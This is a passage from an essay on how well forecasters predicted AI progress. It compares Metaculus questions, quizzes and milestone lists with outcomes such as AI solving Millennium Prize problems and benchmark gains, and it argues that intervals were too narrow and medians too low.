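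Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a range that begins in January 2030, so forecasters can only assign a combined probability to all earlier dates. The 17 people who answered gave 26.5% to dates before 2030, with a median of December 2035 and a 75% quantile of August 2045. Someone who expected a solution in 2026 would have given the same answer as someone who expected one in 2029. The question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review, so the date that counts could be well after 2026.

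Another Metaculus question set no date. *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) asked whether AI would be the one to solve the next problem, and in November 2025 the forecast was 38%. That is much closer to what happened than 2.5% or 4%, but the two kinds of forecast don't conflict, because a forecaster could think both that AI had a good chance of solving the next problem and that nobody would solve one for a decade.

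Yes/no questions also fail to measure the scale of what followed. AI solved two problems within eleven weeks, but a panellist who expected one solution will receive the same score as one who expected several. Taleb and colleagues identify the same weakness in yes/no forecasts of pandemics.

Even people with access to the strongest models were surprised. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had a new model attempt all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after rumours that two had been solved. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." But the company spent millions of dollars on computing for the attempt, so its staff presumably thought success was possible. Brown's statement could mean he had put the chance of success at 2% or at 40%, and a stated probability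 would have shown which.

### Checking ranges before the outcomes arrive

Most people never give their expectations about AI to a forecasting panel or platform. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) has a quiz of about 30 questions where readers can record theirs. For half the questions, readers give the probability of an event, and for the rest they give a low and a high value that they are 90% sure the answer will fall between. Readers can ask for a reminder of their predictions each January from 2026 to 2030. Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote the quiz because many people he spoke to were very confident about AI's future, and he thought they would have been just as confident and completely wrong five years earlier.

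A quiz like this can reveal overprecision before any of the questions resolve. Suppose ten readers give 90% ranges for the same benchmark score, and no single score falls inside more than six of the ranges. At least four ranges will then miss, whatever the score turns out to be. On one question this could be bad luck, but if it were true of most questions, the group could not be calibrated. Agreement, however, doesn't show that a group is calibrated. Ten readers might all give 10% to 20%, and the 2021 forecasts for MATH show that such agreement may mean little.

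Readers can also compare their own ranges for different dates. If someone gives a range of 40% to 60% for a score in 2027 and an equally wide range for 2030, they are assuming that three more years add no uncertainty. That would make sense only if the score were close to its maximum.

Forecasters can also state a range by naming tasks. In January 2026, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence listed an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. It gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. This resembles giving the 20% and 80% quantiles of AI ability, with tasks in place of numbers. If the probabilities are right, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones.

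Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the tasks in August, with more than four months to go.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done: finish a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old | Not done: match a practised top player at a new card game |
| Organising events | Unclear: plan a child's birthday party | Not done: plan a wedding for 100 guests |
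| Video | Close: a coherent four-minute film | Not done: a ten-minute film of festival quality |
| Designing games | Probably done: a basic two-hour visual novel | Not done: a ten-hour game as good as an admired one |
| Mathematics | Done: the hardest Olympiad problem of 2026 | Arguably done: a paper fit for a top journal |

The author judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast. Yet most of the easier tasks were done or nearly done and one harder task was arguably done, which is close to what the stated probabilities implied. AI agents had already found formally checked proofs for more than a dozen open questions, so the doubt about the mathematics paper was whether an AI could explain its work well enough. The author also thought that the two video tasks were too close together, because most of the difficulty of a ten-minute film may lie in making four coherent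 minutes. Placing tasks too close together is like giving too narrow an interval, and a forecaster could notice it before any film existed.

### Did the format or the forecasters' view of the trend cause the misses?

Wider intervals would have covered most of these outcomes. For each forecast, the table gives the log standard deviation that would put the outcome exactly on the 95% quantile, assuming the rise is lognormally distributed with the forecast as its median. The starting point for LiveCodeBench Pro is one problem solved out of 15.

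| Quantity | Forecast rise | Actual rise | Ratio | Log standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, to June 2022 | 5.8 points | 43.4 points | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), to 2026 | 7 points | at least 27 points | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| AI company revenue, 2025 | $11.3 billion | $25.7 billion | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 27 points | 47 points | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 1.4 | 0.2 |

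Every outcome except MATH would have fallen inside the 90% interval of a forecaster with the running example's log standard deviation of 1. That forecaster would have given a rise as large as the one on MATH about a 2% chance. To include the actual MATH score, the 90% interval would have had to run from about 8% to 50%, for a forecast only a year ahead. An interval that wide, though it sounds useless, would have correctly shown that nobody knew how fast scores would rise.

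Wider intervals alone would not have fixed the forecasts, because most of the large misses were on the same side. If a forecaster's medians are always too low, outcomes will cluster in the upper half of even very wide intervals. Someone planning for the typical case would still have been misled about revenue or Cybench, however high the 95% quantile was.

Some errors went the other way. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and expected public concern about technology to be three times as high as it turned out to be. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus from July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasts leaned towards faster progress. Adding a fixed amount to every AI forecast would therefore be a poor remedy. The forecasts that were too low were mostly for quantities that depended on what the best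 models could do or how many people paid for them.

None of these projects asked comparable groups about the same AI quantity in two formats and then scored both against the outcome, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the question format from the effect of forecasters' views of the trend. The evidence suggests that their views of the trend mattered more. Low forecasts appeared among medians, distributions and probabilities, and Samotsvety's forecast was too low on a tool without limits. The format still caused some problems. The limit on standard deviations probably made the MMLU forecasts too narrow, the old baseline lowered the revenue forecasts, and a date range starting in 2030 hid what forecasters thought about 2026.

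No project here asked for surprise bounds either. For dates, the early bound would have been the useful one, since AI's largest surprises came years before the median forecast. LEAP asked about the fixed years 2027, 2030 and 2040. Asking "How soon would this have to happen to surprise you?" might have prompted a panellist to consider a solution in 2026. It would have done little for a panellist who believed that AI first needed an entirely new design, because that person's early bound would have been well after 2026.
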